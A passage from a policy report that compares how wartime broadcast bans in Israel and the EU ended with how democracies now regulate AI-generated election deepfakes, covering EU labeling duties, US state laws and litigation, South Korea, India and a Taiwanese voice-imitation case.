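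The law applied only during the wartime state of emergency and expired unless regularly extended. In May 2025 the Knesset renewed it for six months, as JNS's *Knesset advances bill to permanently ban 'Al Jazeera'* reports. A ceasefire halted the war in Gaza that October, and on 1 December the Knesset voted to end the state of emergency. Under its original terms, the law should then have lapsed.

Later that month the Knesset voted 22 to 10 to keep the law until the end of 2027, whether or not there is an emergency. The Times of Israel's *Knesset extends authorities' power to ban broadcasts deemed harmful to security* (2025) quotes the communications minister, Shlomo Karhi, who wrote that terrorist channels were unacceptable "in normal times as well as under a state of emergency". The sunset clause forced a vote, but the majority used that vote to remove the condition that had justified the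 law. Far fewer members voted in favour than before, but this may reflect poor attendance as easily as second thoughts, since the number against did not change.

Each ban lasts 90 days, and ministers can renew it. They need only one supporting opinion from a security agency to order a closure. On 18 October 2026 the Israeli government extended the bans on Al Jazeera and Al-Mayadeen, a Lebanese channel, for another three months, the news site NEWSru.co.il reported.

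Courts review the orders, but the channels cannot see the evidence. In late October a district court approved the restrictions for the thirteenth time (Persico, 2026, *המחוזי אישר בפעם ה-13 הגבלת שידורי אל-ג'זירה ואל-מיאדין*, "District court approves limits on Al Jazeera and Al-Mayadeen broadcasts for the 13th time"). The judge had seen secret material that, in his view, established real harm to state security, and he concluded that it did not matter that the war had stopped. In June, Persico had reported on Al Jazeera's appeal to the Supreme Court, in which the network complained that it could not answer accusations it had not read. Justice Kasher agreed that a legal battle should not take place in the dark, but said that security required it here and advised the network to withdraw its appeal.

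RT France had a better hearing in Luxembourg, where it could argue over examples of its own broadcasts. The Israeli procedure is weak on voice and explanation by Tyler's standards, whatever the secret file contains. Al Jazeera's regular viewers, many of them Arab citizens of Israel, probably feel this most, and a national survey could miss their reaction as easily as that of RT's viewers.

### The EU's renewable ban

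The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2022/351* (2022) requires Russian aggression and propaganda to end before the ban on RT and Sputnik can be lifted, and sets no end date. In June 2022 the Council set the same condition when it provided for a ban on three more Russian channels, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. But the Council put the RT and Sputnik ban into its existing package of economic sanctions against Russia, which expires unless the member states renew it.

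The EU renewed its ban on Russian broadcasters every six months until June 2026, when it extended the ban for a full year for the first time, according to Reform.news' *European Union Extends Russia Sanctions by One Year* (2026). The ban now runs to 31 July 2027. The official announcement, the Council of the EU's *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026), lists the suspended broadcasters alongside restrictions on oil, banks and technology.

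Because sanctions need unanimity, any one government could in theory end the ban on RT by refusing to renew the package. In practice, refusing would also put the oil and banking sanctions at risk. The renewals are therefore weak evidence that governments still think the ban is necessary, and moving to a yearly vote has halved how often they must reconsider it.

The condition would also be hard to satisfy. A ceasefire is easy to observe, but the Council would still have to decide whether Russian outlets had stopped producing propaganda, and it is unlikely ever to be sure. Price's condition in 1945 was a single event that any newspaper reader could recognise.

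### How the endings compare

The comparison excludes Ukraine's controls because its war with Russia continues and martial law is still in force. It is also too early to tell whether the EU's ban will outlast the war.

| Control | Who could end it | End date in the law? | How long it lasted after the fighting | What happened to those punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Office of Censorship | President | No, but Price planned for victory day | Press code: one day; Office: three months | Forfeitures under the mail and cable rules stood |
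| US Sedition Act | Congress | No | Two years and four months | Commutations from 1921, general pardon in 1933, no compensation |
| French press censorship | Government | No | Eleven months | Some amnesties for wartime offences |
| British Defence Regulations, 1939 | Ministers, or Parliament by not renewing the Act | Yes, yearly | Press censorship: within weeks; Act: six months | Few press prosecutions to undo |
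| US Espionage Act | Congress | No | Still in force | Roosevelt's 1933 pardon covered the First World War cases |
| British notices | Government and media committee | No | Still in use | No penalty for ignoring a notice |
| Israel's military censor | Knesset | No | Still in force | Mostly blocks reports before publication |
| Israel's Al Jazeera law | Knesset; ministers for each ban | Yes, now 31 December 2027 | Over a year since the Gaza ceasefire | Channel still banned |
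| EU ban on RT and Sputnik | Council, acting unanimously to renew | Yes, now 31 July 2027 | War continues | RT France lost its case; some individuals face prosecution |

An end date in the law did not reliably end a control. The American press code had none and stopped in a day, while Israel's law had one and has outlasted the emergency it was written for. The attitude of the people who held the power and the work needed to undo what they had done seem to have mattered more. Price's staff could withdraw a set of requests by sending a bulletin, but nothing could undo the nearly three years Debs spent in prison.

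### Did a quick ending restore trust?

The direct evidence is very thin. Journalists approved of the way American censorship ended. Five hundred of them gave Price a scroll of thanks at a reception in Washington that September, and Sweeney quotes several newspapers that praised him. But they had approved of Price before August 1945, so their praise doesn't show that the quick ending won back confidence they had lost.

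No regular survey measured Americans' trust in government when the Second World War ended. In 1958, when the American National Election Study first included the question, about 73 per cent of respondents said they trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time. That is high by later standards, but thirteen years of prosperity and the Korean War had come in between, and there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

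The least damaging systems were probably also the easiest to end quickly. Price's press and broadcasting divisions had only sixteen staff each at the end of 1942, according to CJR. They left nobody in prison and had little to hide, so closing them embarrassed nobody. Officials who had jailed their critics had more to lose by reopening the question, and freeing those prisoners meant facing veterans and newspapers that still considered the prisoners traitors. If so, a quick ending is mainly a sign that a control had done little damage.

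Comparing a mild control that lasted with a harsh one that ended quickly would help to separate the effect of an ending from the effect of the control itself. The British notices are a mild control that has lasted, and they suggest that the public can live with a permanent restriction if it is narrow and carries no penalty. For a harsh control that ended quickly, the best evidence comes from the American school bans on teaching German. In June 1923, in *Meyer v. Nebraska* and related cases, the Supreme Court struck down such laws, including Ohio's, which was then four years old. But Fouka found that men who had been of school age under the bans in Ohio and Indiana were less likely to volunteer for the army in the early 1940s. Almost twenty years after the laws ended, their effect on the people they targeted had not been undone.

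## What democracies now restrict in AI-generated content

Most of the rules democracies have written for AI-generated content come from peacetime legislatures and concern elections, fraud and sexual images more often than war. Some require a notice on the content, either a visible label or a watermark, which is a signal that software can detect. Others ban certain content in the weeks before a vote, order platforms to remove it, or let people sue over it. One law can do several of these things, as California's AB 2839 did before a federal judge ruled against it.

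### Labels and watermarks in the European Union

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, puts separate duties on the companies that make AI systems and the organisations that use them. A company that offers a system for generating text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. An organisation that publishes a deepfake must tell people it is artificial by the time they first see or hear it. A mark that only software can detect does not satisfy this duty, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, because people must be able to notice the disclosure without special tools.

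Under the EU's AI Act, deepfakes include false images of places, objects and events as well as people, so a realistic fake of a burning power station counts. Organisations must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about politics, health, security and similar matters. They are exempt if a knowledgeable person has reviewed the substance, not just the spelling, and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it.

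The EU's AI Act does not require people to label deepfakes they make for personal reasons and post on social media, unless they regularly earn money this way. Satirists have a lighter duty. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 50*, they need only disclose the fake in a way "that does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". So a voter who posts a deepfake of a candidate taking a bribe breaks no rule in Article 50. The software that made the video should have marked it, but viewers will see no label unless the platform checks for that mark and displays one.

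National market surveillance authorities, which also police product safety, enforce most of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. The Commission's AI Office supervises some systems, including those built into the largest platforms. Regulators can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, and the company can challenge the fine in court. Article 50 does not provide for deleting a post, sets no deadline for acting on a particular deepfake and has no end date.

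The duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that had entered into force a few days earlier, delayed one of them. It gave makers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. The European Union explains in the law's preamble that they needed time to adapt without disrupting the market. Publishers of deepfakes got no delay. The longer postponements, to December 2027 and August 2028, cover systems that the Act classes as high-risk, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, from 2 December 2026.

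Companies had little time to study the details. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code in June on how to mark and label content. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) followed on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duties began. Companies must meet these duties whether or not they sign the code. Those that sign can rely on it to show that they comply, while the rest must prove it some other way and can expect more questions from regulators.

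### Bans before elections

The United States has no federal law on AI-generated political advertisements, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), so states have written their own. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* counts 31 states with such laws. Public Citizen's *Tracker* lists enacted laws in 33, but that includes Massachusetts, whose provision expired in February 2025, and Hawaii, whose law a court has struck down.

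Most of these states let campaigns use AI if they disclose it. California's AB 2355, for example, requires political committees to add the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. Colorado also requires the file's metadata to record which tool made the deepfake and when. The laws most often apply for 90 days before an election, though Texas's applies for 30. They typically exempt news organisations, platforms and material that reasonable viewers would recognise as satire.

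Maryland, Minnesota and Texas ban deceptive election deepfakes even with a disclaimer, according to MultiState. MultiState also lists Oregon, but that is probably a mistake, because Oregon's 2024 law only requires campaigns to disclose synthetic media.

Opponents have fought Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes harder than any other. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, reprints the text as the legislature passed it in 2023. The law made it a crime to share a deepfake within 90 days before an election without the consent of the person shown, if the sharer knew or should have known that it was fake and meant to injure a candidate or influence the result. Prosecutors decide whether to bring charges, and a defendant can contest them at trial.

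A criminal trial would finish long after the election, so the law also lets prosecutors, the person depicted or an injured candidate ask a judge to order someone to stop sharing a deepfake. The judge can act within days but is not required to. The legislature amended the law in 2024, adding that a candidate convicted under it forfeits the nomination or office. The law has no end date.

In December 2023, South Korea's parliament added Article 82-8 to the Public Official Election Act. For 90 days before a vote, nobody may make, edit, distribute, screen or post AI-generated sound, images or video for campaigning if people would find it hard to tell from reality. Violators can face up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 to 50 million won. Outside the 90 days, campaigners may use such material if they label it. The National Election Commission looks for violations and can ask websites to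 delete the material without first going to court. The person who posted it can then file an objection with the commission.

The South Korean rule covers flattering deepfakes as well as damaging ones, so a candidate can break it by releasing an AI video of themselves. The ban therefore restricts campaign speech more than Minnesota's does, but it also gives officials fewer chances to favour one side, because they don't have to judge whether a video harms anyone. They must still decide what counts as campaigning and what looks real.

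### Orders to platforms

California's AB 2655, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024, would have required large platforms to remove deceptive deepfakes of candidates close to elections within 72 hours of a user's report. Candidates, officials and government lawyers could have sought a court order against a platform that failed to comply, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. Platforms would have made the first decision on every report, knowing they could be sued only for leaving a post up.

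X Corp., which owns the social network X, and the video platform Rumble were among those that sued over AB 2655, California's anti-deepfake law. The federal judge John Mendez ruled against the law on 5 August 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports. He relied on Section 230, the federal law that generally shields online services from liability for what their users post, and did not rule on the free speech arguments. Section 230 constrains states but not Congress, which in 2025 passed the Take It Down Act. The act requires platforms to remove sexual images posted without the consent of the person shown, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request.

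A Maryland law that took effect on 1 June 2026 requires the state administrator of elections to act on credible reports of election misinformation, according to Biometric Update's *Election deepfake laws spread across US ahead of 2026 midterms*.

Amendments to India's Information Technology Rules, which set the conditions under which platforms escape liability for users' posts, took effect on 20 February 2026. Services that let people create realistic synthetic audio or video must label it and embed permanent data about its origin. The largest social networks must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer with technical tools and label synthetic content. An earlier draft required the label to cover at least 10 per cent of an image, but the government dropped this after objections.

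The same amendments cut the time for obeying a removal order from 36 hours to three. The order can come from a court or from a sufficiently senior official, who must give reasons. The three-hour limit covers any content that the government considers unlawful, whether or not it is AI-generated, on grounds that include national security, public order and defamation. Platforms must act on some complaints about intimate or impersonating images within two hours. The rules have no expiry date, and users get no hearing before their posts are removed. They can complain to the platform, appeal to a government-appointed committee or go to a High Court, but all of these take longer than three hours.

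### Letting people sue

Arizona's HB 2394, enacted in May 2024, relies on private lawsuits. A candidate or any citizen of the state can sue over a digital impersonation, according to a bill summary carried by Common Dreams (2025). In most political cases, the remedy is a judge's declaration that the recording is an impersonation. A plaintiff can win damages or a removal order only in narrower circumstances, such as when the fake shows them in a sexual act.

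The video therefore usually stays online, and the candidate gets an authoritative statement that it is false. People can still watch it and judge for themselves, which they could not do if officials had it removed. However, a declaration reaches fewer people than a lurid video and may come after voting has started.

California's AB 2839 also relied on lawsuits, but with far stronger remedies. Anyone who received a deceptive election video could sue for damages and legal costs from whoever made it or passed it on. The government could sue too.

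### Kohls v. Bonta

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political satire under the name Mr Reagan, posted a fake campaign advertisement for Vice President Kamala Harris, which he labelled a parody. In it, an AI imitation of Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video on X and, on 17 September, signed AB 2655 and AB 2839. Kohls's lawyers sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him. The satirical website The Babylon Bee and the humorist Kelly Chang Rickert later joined the case.

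AB 2839 took effect immediately. It covered audio and video intentionally created or altered by digital means that a reasonable person would take for authentic. The law prohibited such material if it showed a candidate doing or saying something they had not and was "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or chances. Similar rules covered fakes of election officials, voting machines and ballots. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the ban on deceptive AI-generated election content applied for 120 days before an election. Satirists had to add a disclaimer in large type to comply.

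Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 on 2 October 2024, about a month before the presidential election, and the state did not appeal at that stage. He ruled against the whole law on 29 August 2025 in the *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025).

Both sides agreed that the law had to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest test in American free speech cases. The government must show a compelling reason for the restriction and prove that no less restrictive measure would achieve the same end. This is tougher than the proportionality test that the EU's General Court applied to RT France, although both require a legitimate aim.

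Mendez accepted California's reason. The state had shown real examples, including calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice before the 2024 New Hampshire primary and told people not to vote. Its expert gave evidence that political deepfakes can change voters' behaviour and confuse some into not voting.

The law failed because of how it restricted content. It punished false content that could harm a candidate but allowed false content that could help one, which Mendez regarded as viewpoint discrimination. It let candidates and broadcasters use deceptive material with a disclaimer but barred others from doing so. Fraud and defamation law generally requires proof that someone believed the content or suffered harm, but this law did not.

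The state's lawyers argued that the law did not threaten satire, because nobody would mistake satire for an authentic record. But people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for real ones, and the state had earlier conceded that a voter could have believed the Harris video, which had prompted the law. When Mendez asked at the hearing whether that video broke the law, the state's lawyers took no position, which helped persuade Mendez that the law was too vague. Mendez also gave the example of a fake in which a candidate calls for open borders, which might cost the candidate some votes and win others.

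Mendez concluded that the disclaimer requirement "would kill the joke" because the text would fill the screen in many videos. Lawyers for California suggested saving the rule by dropping its type-size requirement. Mendez replied that the remaining rule would require labels on satire but not on fakes made to deceive voters. The EU's lighter duty for satirists avoids part of this problem, although it still requires some disclosure.

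Mendez suggested narrower laws that might survive in court. A state could punish false statements about the time, place or manner of voting, or falsehoods that actually intimidate voters or stop them from voting. It could limit the right to sue to candidates whom a false statement had actually harmed. It could also pay for public education and leave other falsehoods to fact-checkers.

California's expert warned that deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counter. The plaintiffs' expert said that X's Community Notes, which lets users attach corrections to posts, and the company's AI chatbot, Grok, were already working on a large scale. Mendez did not have to decide which expert was right, because the state carried the burden of proof and had not shown that the milder methods would fail.

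The order bars state officials from enforcing AB 2839 against the named plaintiffs only, so the statute remains law for everyone else. California appealed on 19 September 2025, and the appeal also covers AB 2655. The two sides filed their main briefs with the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in January and March 2026. The court had announced no ruling by late 2026.

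### Minnesota, Hawaii and Montana

Kohls also challenged Minnesota's law, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state representative. The trial judge ruled against them without deciding the free speech question. The judge found that Kohls lacked standing, a sufficient personal stake in the case, because viewers would recognise his labelled parodies as parodies and the law therefore did not threaten his work. Franson had standing but had waited 16 months after the law passed to ask for an emergency order. The Eighth Circuit agreed on both points on 9 February 2026, so Minnesota could continue enforcing the law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

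The state's expert on deepfakes submitted a declaration citing articles that an AI chatbot had invented. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*, the judge excluded the declaration because the error had damaged its credibility.

X Corp. filed a separate suit in 2025. Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* reports that a judge declined to rule for the company early that December because it had not shown that the law could harm it. The appeals court later denied Kohls and Franson a rehearing, and their case is on hold for possible coordination with X's. Minnesota's ban has survived several challenges without any court deciding whether it is constitutional. Someone who wants to post a realistic fake without a label still doesn't know whether a prosecution would succeed, so a cautious person probably won't post it.

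Courts elsewhere have reached the free speech question and ruled against the states. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) describes a ruling of 30 January 2026 in another case that the Babylon Bee brought. Judge Shanlyn Park permanently barred Hawaii from enforcing a law that made it an offence to distribute deceptive media in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people vote. In September, a federal judge also ruled against Montana's law on undisclosed AI in political advertisements, siding with a political action committee accused of breaking it, as Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. Charles (2026), in *Judge Blocks Montana From Enforcing This Law Against AI Deepfakes*, a report for the conservative site Townhall, also attributes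 the decision to free speech grounds.

Most states have chosen to require labels on AI-generated content rather than ban it, partly because labeling seemed legally safer. The Montana ruling suggests that American courts may still strike down labeling requirements. Judges usually treat compelled speech as seriously as censorship, at least when the subject is politics.

Laws against sexual deepfakes have fared better so far. Minnesota banned AI "nudification" in May 2026 by 197 votes to one, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). xAI sued five days before the ban took effect, and a judge twice refused to suspend it, partly because the company had waited so long. The judge ruled on urgency and did not decide the law's merits. Still, the vote shows that legislators can agree much more easily on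 this kind of harm than on what counts as a misleading joke about a candidate.

### Do AI fakes need a law of their own?

Supporters of the state laws argue mainly that other remedies come too late. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that campaigns for the laws, warns that someone could release a fake days or hours before an election, leaving no time to debunk it. Defamation cases commonly take years, and American judges rarely order a speaker to be silent before a trial. Damages awarded after an election would not change its result. Public Citizen also argues that the states must act because Congress has not.

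Critics answer that the harm comes from the deception, whatever the tool. An actor imitating a candidate on the phone, or an editor cutting half a sentence from a real recording, can mislead voters as effectively as an AI system. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, published by AEI, called the Hawaii decision an important victory for satire over an overly broad law. Two free speech and technology groups backed the California plaintiffs on appeal (*Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom*, 2026). The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, whose work Mendez cites, thinks a narrow law might punish lies about how elections work, but that the law should leave lies about candidates alone.

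Both supporters and opponents of special deepfake laws can cite the New Hampshire calls. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, arranged them two days before the primary in January 2024, when the state had no law on election deepfakes. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million under existing rules on deceptive caller identification, so officials did not need a special law to penalize him. But the fine came in September, eight months after the vote. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. By then the state had passed two deepfake laws.

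The critics have the better argument on false claims about when and where to vote. Such claims are easy to check, involve no opinion, and can be banned by a law that covers leaflets as well as cloned voices. Their argument is weaker for a realistic fake of a candidate that appears the night before a vote, because existing law can do little until the damage is done. But the need to act quickly does not by itself justify a rule as wide as AB 2839, which covered videos that nobody had believed and let strangers sue. A fast court declaration like Arizona's would address the timing problem with much less risk to satire, though no one has yet shown that voters notice such declarations.

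These laws are also only loosely "technology-specific." AB 2839 covered any digital alteration, so ordinary video editing could violate it, while South Korea's rule covers material made with AI "and other" technology. A narrower definition would miss older methods of deception, and a wider one would cover more ordinary editing.

### Election rules and security rules

Few of these measures rest on war. The table sets out the main examples by the reason that governments gave for them.

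| Rule | What it does | Who decides | Main reason given | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Compels labels and watermarks | National authorities and the AI Office | Preventing deception and manipulation | In force |
| Minnesota election law | Bans some deepfakes before votes | Prosecutors and courts | Election integrity | In force, under challenge |
| South Korea, Article 82-8 | Bans realistic AI campaign material for 90 days | Election commission, prosecutors and courts | Fair elections | In force |
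| India's 2026 rules | Compel labels and fast removal | Senior officials or courts | Online harm, with security and public order among the grounds for removal | In force |
| Arizona HB 2394 | Lets candidates and citizens sue | Judges | Protecting people from impersonation | In force |
| California AB 2655 | Ordered platforms to remove deepfakes | Platforms, then courts | Election integrity | Struck down, on appeal |
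| California AB 2839 | Banned deceptive content, with lawsuits to enforce it | Courts, on a complaint by any recipient | Election integrity | Barred against the plaintiffs, on appeal |

India's removal power comes closest to a wartime control, because officials can use it on security grounds within hours, but it also applies in peacetime. Taiwan, which is under threat of attack from China, has an election deepfake law. Lawmakers who worry about foreign interference have mostly written rules that apply to everybody, since a video alone doesn't show whether a foreign intelligence service or an ordinary person made it. The EU's ban on RT and Sputnik avoided that difficulty by naming the publishers.

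Elections come on a known timetable, which weakens the case for borrowing wartime arguments to regulate them. The General Court accepted the EU's haste partly because a war had broken out on the EU's borders. Before an election, a legislature can write its rules, consult the public and let courts review them years in advance. Yet California enacted AB 2839 seven weeks before a presidential election, with immediate effect.

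A ban tied to an election at least ends automatically. South Korea's begins 90 days before each vote and stops applying on polling day, without any minister having to give up a power. Sunset clauses on the laws themselves are less dependable. California's first election deepfake law, AB 730 of 2019, was due to expire in 2023, but in 2022 the legislature postponed the expiry to 2027.

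## How rules on AI-generated content can lose trust

Taiwan has had a law on election deepfakes since 2023, but by May 2026 nobody had asked a platform to remove anything under it. In July 2026 the police instead used ordinary criminal law against a satirist who had imitated the president's voice. The video stayed online, but the dispute raised most of the suspicions that wartime censors faced.

### The president's voice

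On 24 July Wei Chun-yu, a satirist and former official of the Kuomintang (KMT), the main opposition party, released a short video about cooking oil contaminated with a carcinogen. The narrator, whose voice is almost identical to President Lai Ching-te's, says, "My name is benzopyrene. I am a Group 1 carcinogen." *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works* (Lin, 2026) explains that the video was meant to draw people to a KMT protest the next day over the government's handling of the scandal.

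Hardly anyone could have thought that President Lai was confessing to being a chemical. But according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1647*, police said that people could mistake the voice for his, and later confirmed that AI had generated it.

Officers from the Criminal Investigation Bureau went to Wei's home on 25 July, the day of the protest. Wei said they asked whether he had made the video and whether he would take it down. TVBS's *「油不得你」疑AI深偽賴清德聲音* (2026) reports that the Bureau said it had received a complaint about the video and was checking it. Prosecutors opened a forgery case on 28 July.

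The government's side gave several versions of that conversation. The National Police Agency said the officers only wanted to verify facts and never asked for a removal. The Interior Ministry told the legislature on 29 July that the police had not compelled Wei to remove the video or limited what he could say, according to SETN's *《油不得你》涉AI深偽賴清德聲音！* (2026). That does not rule out a request. Two days earlier, the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which Lai chairs, had said that the police gave notice to take the video down, as the law allowed, according to Taiwanhot's *AI深偽賴清德聲音遭「查水表」* (2026).

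The party may have misunderstood what the police did, but the government was asking people to believe its account of a deception while its own side disagreed about the facts. Byron Price's wartime press office had promised to avoid this kind of suspicion by making its requests to American editors public. A request from a police officer at the door is also harder to refuse than a bulletin sent to a newspaper, since the person cannot know what will happen if they refuse. Wei left the video up and soon faced a forgery case, and other satirists may see a connection even if there was none.

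### Satire, forgery and the charge of a double standard

According to SETN's *藍營AI變造賴清德聲音！* (2026), Kuo Ya-hui, spokeswoman for the president's office, said that a democracy protects humour and satire but that nobody may use another person's voice, and that imitating the head of state deliberately confused the public. The DPP argued that Taiwan's Supreme Court already treats a voiceprint as personal data. The Interior Ministry thought the video might also be defamatory.

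KMT legislators asked whether the country had become a police state. In CNA's *AI仿賴總統聲音影片遭查* (2026), they complained that officials were slow to act on food safety but investigated citizens at once, and asked whether the president's dignity mattered more than people's health. The attack was effective because it did not depend on whether Wei had broken the law. It suggested a motive for the visit that voters already angry about the oil could easily accept. Taipei's KMT mayor, Chiang Wan-an, called the case political persecution.

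The DPP replied that the opposition had gone to the police over fakes of its politicians. ETtoday, a Taiwanese news site, lists complaints by Ko Wen-je, the former leader of the smaller Taiwan People's Party, and the KMT legislator Lu Ming-che about AI imitations of their voices. It also reports that police arrested a man in March 2026. The authorities had therefore treated voice imitation as a possible crime before anyone imitated Lai.

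The KMT could still point to other cases involving the government's critics. Lingua Sinica's *Demonstration Deception* reports that Huang Kuo-chang, Ko's successor as party chairman, faced a criminal investigation after he questioned the justice minister in the legislature and played a fabricated recording that he called a "demonstration tape". Neither list of examples shows whether the police were neutral. Finding out would require counting all the complaints by party and recording how long police took to act on each.

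### What the elections added

Taiwan was to hold local elections in November, and politicians on both sides soon dominated the argument. Chiang announced that he had asked Wei's team to make the video and told the government to pursue him instead. On 31 July the DPP mayor of Tainan, Huang Wei-che, played four audio clips at a press conference in Taipei, three of them AI imitations of Chiang, as SETN's *開戰了！* (2026) describes. A Taipei city official said that prosecutors should investigate Huang too.

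On 3 August a DPP politician who planned to stand in the elections filed a criminal complaint against Chiang. *AI音檔轉戰司法！* (Liu, 2026) reports that the KMT side filed one against Huang and a DPP legislator. Prosecutors now had complaints against both parties before an election, so any decision would look partisan to somebody. CNA reports that the DPP mayor of Kaohsiung, Chen Chi-mai, said faking either man's voice was wrong and urged prosecutors to act quickly.

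Chinese media also used the case. Xiamen TV's *用AI合成赖清德声音 竟然遭警察上门做笔录* (2026) told viewers that Lai's government was quicker to send police to its critics than to investigate the oil. Russian media have used Ukraine's reporting restrictions similarly. A broad or clumsy restriction makes such stories easier to write.

Taiwan's officials had reasons to worry about fakes of President Lai. In September 2025 a national security official described a YouTube channel that had published an AI-generated conversation between Lai and the vice-president. The channel called its work entertainment, but much of it repeated Beijing's messages, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The dean of a Taiwanese law school, quoted by SETN, argued that impersonating a head of state is a matter of national security. The dean recalled the deepfake early in Russia's invasion in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared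 to tell Ukrainians to surrender.

That argument is strong for a false order to surrender, which could get people killed within hours, but much weaker for a talking carcinogen in an advertisement for a protest. The government would have been safer if it had publicly made that distinction at the start.

### The election law nobody used

Article 51-3 of Taiwan's Public Officials Election and Recall Act lets a candidate ask the police to examine a suspicious recording. If the police confirm it is a deepfake, the candidate can demand that platforms remove it, and the platforms must act within two days or face fines from the Central Election Commission. The commission must receive a copy of every request. After Lin pressed for the figure, the commission told its open data advisory group that it had received none by May 2026.

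Lin blames several features of the law. Apart from people involved in a recall vote, only those standing or planning to stand for office can use it, and they must wait for the official notice of an election, usually 40 to 120 days before the vote. Lai was not standing in the local elections, so the law would not have helped him.

The timing also excluded an earlier suspected fake. In August 2023, when Ko was running for president but the election was still months away, several news organisations received an email with a 58-second recording in which a voice like Ko's accused Lai's team of paying people to welcome Lai in the United States. Investigators thought it was most likely a deepfake, according to the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Seeing is not believing*.

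Lin also objects that the police, not a court, decide whether a recording is a deepfake. The law defines a deepfake as content that "convincingly performs speech and actions" that were not the real person's, but gives no test for when an imitation is convincing enough. A police laboratory may be able to tell whether software made a voice, but a judge is better placed to decide whether the result deceives people or is recognisable satire. Police answer to the government, so the president's opponents will be suspicious of even a sound technical finding about a video mocking the president.

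A count of zero does not prove that the law is useless, since few serious fakes may have appeared during the period it covers. Lin notes that Taiwan's separate laws against sexual and scam deepfakes do get used. The law's narrow scope was meant to protect free expression, and no one has challenged it in court. But its limits did not protect Wei in July 2026, because the police could use the general forgery law, which has no such limits. One legal scholar, interviewed for CNA's *AI深偽政治宣傳恐危害民主* (2026), proposed requiring a clear label on political content that imitates someone with AI, and clearer penalties for passing a fake off as real. Such a rule would at least have made clear to Wei what he had to do before he published.

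### When the detector or the platform is wrong

In late 2023, weeks before Taiwan's presidential election, a video appeared to show Cheng Wen-tsan, then vice-premier, entering a hotel room with a woman. The police ran it through deepfake detection software but could not reach a firm conclusion. An editorial in the Taipei Times (2023) reported that the test put the chance of a deepfake at about 60 per cent. That result would not support a removal under Article 51-3. An authority with such a result would risk suppressing authentic evidence about a politician if it removed the video, and might help a forger if it did not.

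Detecting AI in a recording also doesn't establish whether the recording is lawful. People now use AI for ordinary editing, so software may correctly find traces of it in an honest picture. In 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began labeling images "Made with AI" if their files contained standard signals from AI tools. Photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs they had only retouched. In July Meta changed the wording to "AI info" and explained that some editing software added the signals even after minor changes.

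Meta left those pictures online, but deleting a post does more damage. One-sided liability, as in California's AB 2655, and short deadlines, as in India, both make deletion the safer choice for a company unsure about a post. How many lawful posts it deletes along with the unlawful ones depends on how common the fakes are.

An election authority that calls a genuine recording fake would probably lose public trust. The nearest wartime equivalent is a false denial, such as the Admiralty's concealment of the sinking of the *Audacious*, after which British readers lost confidence in official statements. An honest error may do less harm than a lie, but outsiders cannot easily tell them apart. Price's staff could correct mistakes quickly because editors could telephone them at any hour. A user whose post is removed has no such number to call, and the election may be over before an appeal succeeds.

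### Labels, warnings and doubt about real content

Critics of labels fear that labeling some content will make people doubt everything else. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested this in mid-2024 on 3,861 British adults from a panel drawn at random from postal addresses. Such a panel represents the public better than the volunteers who answer most online surveys.

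Each person read an article, laid out like a BBC News page, on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. A randomly chosen half saw an "AI" icon at the end and a sentence saying ChatGPT had generated the report. The text was otherwise the same. The researchers also varied whether the article was one-sided and whether people first read a short explanation of generative AI, making eight groups of about 480 each.

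| Question | Scale | Effect of the label | Could chance explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the article accurate? | 5 points | 0.16 lower (4.1% of the scale) | Very unlikely |
| Interested in learning more? | 4 points | 0.10 lower (3.2% of the scale) | Unlikely |
| Likely to support the policy? | 5 points | 0.02 lower | Yes |
| Concerned about misinformation in online news? | 5 points | 0.01 lower | Yes |

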